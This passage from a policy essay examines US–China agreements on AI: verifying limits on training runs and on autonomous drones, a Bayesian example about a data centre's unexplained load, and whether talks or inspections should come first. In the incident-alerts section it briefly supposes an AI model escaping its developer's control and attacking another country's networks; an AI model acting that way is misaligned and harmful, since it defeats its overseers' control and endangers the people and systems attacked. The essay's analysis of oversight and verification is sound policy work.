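Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested some of the technology. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that closer access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often make up for gaps in the equipment. An early agreement would therefore require the most intrusive inspections, and each government would have to admit the other's experts when it had the least experience of how they behave. Better equipment would reduce the trust that an agreement needs.

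Most of these methods would not help with the Shenzhen understanding. A drone that waits for a human to approve each attack may be physically identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other in minutes. Inspectors could watch an exercise or read its logs, but neither would show what the drone would do in a war.

### What changes when the weapon is software

A leader who sincerely promises to keep AI under human control can still be wrong. Before calling for the Manchester Compact, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research. Heads of government have always depended on others for technical knowledge, but private companies hold much of the knowledge about AI. Even if Xi and Trump judged each other's sincerity correctly, they would learn little about what a laboratory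 will discover next.

Another difficulty is that AI models may do things their developers did not intend. In the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, American assurances over the hotline soon lost their value because they concerned an ally that the United States did not control. Promises about a model's behaviour could fail for the same reason, and anyone harmed would find it hard to tell an accident from an attack.

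Meeting in person could still teach leaders what their counterparts really think. Reagan learned at Geneva that Gorbachev really feared the planned American missile shield, and Gorbachev learned that Reagan really hated nuclear weapons. If Trump and Xi each discovered that the other feared losing control of AI, they might see a common interest where they now see mainly a race. Their public remarks in Shenzhen don't suggest that they have discovered this, since Xi spoke about control and Trump about the dangers of regulation.

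Inspections are also harder to accept for AI, because an inspector who gained access to a model's weights could copy the weapon itself, whereas one at a missile base could learn only where a missile was and perhaps how to attack it. The pass-or-fail device that Britain and Norway developed for warheads is a good example for AI inspection equipment to follow, but it had to confirm a much simpler fact than that equipment would.

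Private companies may resist too. An American president who agreed to Chinese inspections would have to make American companies let in inspectors from the government of their most important competitors, and the companies could lobby Congress or go to court. Chinese companies have less freedom to refuse, but China's armed forces may object as strongly as Pakistan's did after Lahore. Officials negotiating about AI will often be making promises about property their governments don't own, whereas the Iranian state owned the centrifuges that Moniz and Salehi discussed, and Salehi's own organisation ran them.

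AI also changes faster than treaties usually do. Suppose an agreement bans secret training runs that use 40,000 chips for 100 days, and the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. After two years, a developer could produce an equally capable model with 5,000 chips. Everyone might still be complying with the agreement, but it would no longer prevent what the signatories had feared. SALT I had a slower version of this problem with warheads. An AI agreement would need a consultative commission with the authority to change the agreement's thresholds every few months.

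That commission would have to settle disputes quickly as well. The United States took four years to satisfy itself about the Soviet silos it noticed in 1973, and the Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted six. A secret training run might be over in three months. With less time, it helps more if officials already know whom to call and whether that person's past answers were true. So personal relationships among working officials may be more useful for agreements on AI than for nuclear arms control, even though relationships among leaders may be less useful.

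Military commanders have their own reasons to want control over their weapons, which gives both sides some incentive to keep the Shenzhen understanding in peacetime. In a war, an enemy may jam the radio links through which humans approve attacks, and a drone that can act alone would then be much more useful than one that has to wait for approval. In the earlier model of cheating, the gain would rise sharply while the chance of detection was close to zero. Trust in the other side's president would do little to reduce either side's incentive to cheat.

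In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That may be true, but the US constitution requires Trump to leave office in January 2029, and each side will probably release many new AI models before then. Company leaders can leave even sooner. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, resigned abruptly in November 2026 over a scandal that, according to Ng, involved an alleged Chinese spy. After that, American engineers will probably be more wary of befriending Chinese colleagues, and security officials may discourage such friendships.

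### An unexplained rise in a data centre's load

Suppose states A and B have agreed not to begin a large training run without telling each other. B's analysts notice from satellite images and electricity data that a data centre in A has gone from using 40% of its capacity to 90%. A has announced nothing. The company that runs the data centre may have released a popular product, or it may have begun a secret training run.

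The analysts put the chance of a violation at 20%. B's leaders fear falling behind, so they have decided to abandon their own limit if they think the chance is above 10%. If B can neither ask nor inspect, it abandons the limit. In four out of five such cases, there will have been no violation.

Now give B a channel to an official in A. Suppose an honest government offers a detailed, plausible explanation 90% of the time, and a cheating one manages it 50% of the time. If B hears such an explanation, it should lower its estimate to

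(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.12.

With inspection, B can send a team to check a sample of chips. Suppose the team detects a secret run 95% of the time but raises a false alarm at 10% of innocent sites, because permitted and banned work can look alike. The table shows what B should then believe if the official's explanation and the inspectors' result are independent evidence.

| What B has | What B learns | Chance of a violation |
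|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing more | 20% |
| Channel only | Plausible explanation | 12% |
| Inspection only | Inspectors find nothing | 1.4% |
| Inspection only | Inspectors raise an alarm | 70% |
| Both | Plausible explanation, and inspectors find nothing | 0.8% |
| Both | Plausible explanation, but inspectors raise an alarm | 57% |

Most of the drop in the estimate comes from the inspection. Talking alone leaves the estimate just above B's limit of 10%, and adding a good explanation to a clean inspection lowers it only slightly further.

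The channel would be enough by itself if a cheating government could produce a plausible explanation only 20% of the time, because B's estimate would then fall to about 5%. Whether 20% is realistic depends more on how much detail the two officials exchange than on how well they like each other. If A's official says that the load comes from customers, B can watch whether it drops at night. If he says that the company has moved work from another site, B can look for a fall in load there. A cheating government could fake some of this, but each detail gives it another chance to make a mistake. A's official also needs the authority to call the company and ask for its records, so that he doesn't unknowingly pass on a false story.

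The channel also gives the two sides more time. If a visit takes ten days to arrange, B has to wait while its estimate is twice its limit. An official B trusts can ask it to wait and offer something in the meantime, such as readings from the site's electricity meters. The official can also help after an alarm. In the case with an alarm and a good explanation, there is still a 43% chance that A is innocent, so the two sides need to arrange a second test before either does anything drastic.

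Trust could make the outcome worse, though. Suppose B's limit were 15% instead of 10%. A good explanation would lower the estimate to 12%, and B might cancel the inspection to avoid offending a helpful counterpart. In about one in eight such cases, A would be cheating.

If the suspicious building were not on A's list of declared sites, B might have no right to inspect it. The channel would then be the only quick way to get an answer. This is a reason to agree in advance that inspectors may visit undeclared sites.

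### Talks first or checks first

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology call for Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking to each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder them.

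There is a good case for this, because talks can begin at once, but some of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and a serious incident may happen before it does. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks the countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Monitoring equipment cannot supply those criteria. The Cold War also offers some support, since Washington and Moscow opened their hotline nine years before they agreed on SALT I.

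The best reply is that governments can easily stop talks. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. Both channels failed because of an unrelated dispute, as New START's commission did during the war in Ukraine. The hotline alone did not produce SALT I, which also needed satellites good enough to count launchers.

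Those who put verification first hold that promises about software are worth little unless somebody can check them. Scher and Thiergart argue that agreements about such a high-stakes technology need verification. On this view, talks without checks may do harm by persuading each government that the other is restraining itself. The Shenzhen understanding could have this effect. Bessent's account of it includes a rule that China's public account doesn't, so Americans might now believe that China has accepted that rule.

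But governments can't design verification without talking. They have to decide what counts as a training run, which sites to declare and what inspectors may see. The United States and China would each distrust a verification device that the other had designed alone, however good it was. Building one jointly, as Britain and Norway did, would reduce that distrust. Insisting on complete verification would also delay measures that need hardly any verification.

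Incident alerts are such a measure. If an American model escapes its developer's control and attacks Chinese networks, Washington has a strong reason to tell Beijing before Beijing retaliates. It has much less reason to report a failure that stayed inside an American laboratory, since the report would reveal a weakness and perhaps a new ability. An alert channel should therefore work reasonably well for incidents that the other side would notice anyway, which is enough to make it worth having even if it works poorly for the rest.

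A limit on training is different, because each side would gain by secretly breaking it. The advocates of verification are right in this case, and neither government should give up anything important on the basis of a conversation. But research on monitoring devices will take time, and the US–China dialogue is an obvious place to start it jointly. The two sides could begin with a mock inspection of a data centre that holds no valuable models. The Shenzhen understanding is an intermediate case, since nobody can verify it well. It should be treated as a statement of intentions until both armed forces publish compatible rules.

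### What to use personal relationships for

The evidence supports fairly specific advice for the people who will handle these agreements.

1. **Let leaders break deadlocks, and write down the result before they part.** Vajpayee and Sharif broke one at Lahore, and Obama and Medvedev broke another at Copenhagen. In Miami, Trump and Xi could agree on one sentence about military AI that both governments would publish in both languages.

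2. **Pair technical experts early.** Moniz and Salehi helped the Iran talks along, but they began working together only after the talks had stalled. Each government should name a scientist who understands how developers train and test models, and keep the pair in contact between summits.

3. **Staff the incident channel with people who can get answers.** They need to know their counterparts, but they also need the legal power to demand information from companies and a direct line to the armed forces. A charming official who has to wait a week for a company's lawyers is not much use.

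4. **Bring the likely objectors into the room.** Pakistan's army did not share the goodwill at Lahore. Military officers and company engineers from both countries should take part in the dialogue, partly so that each side can learn what the other's sceptics would need.

5. **Practise with strangers.** The two sides should test the channel regularly and sometimes replace the usual staff without warning. If an alert goes smoothly only when the same two people handle it, the channel depends on them and will fail when one of them leaves.

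A government should never accept a limit on its own AI because its leader believes the other leader, or skip an inspection because a trusted official has given a good explanation. It should also decide in advance how it will respond to a proven violation, so that the choice isn't left to people who want to protect a friendship with the other side.

A government should not treat a leader's promise as evidence of how an AI model will behave. Xi and Trump can each say what they want their country's developers to do, but finding out what a model will actually do requires testing it.
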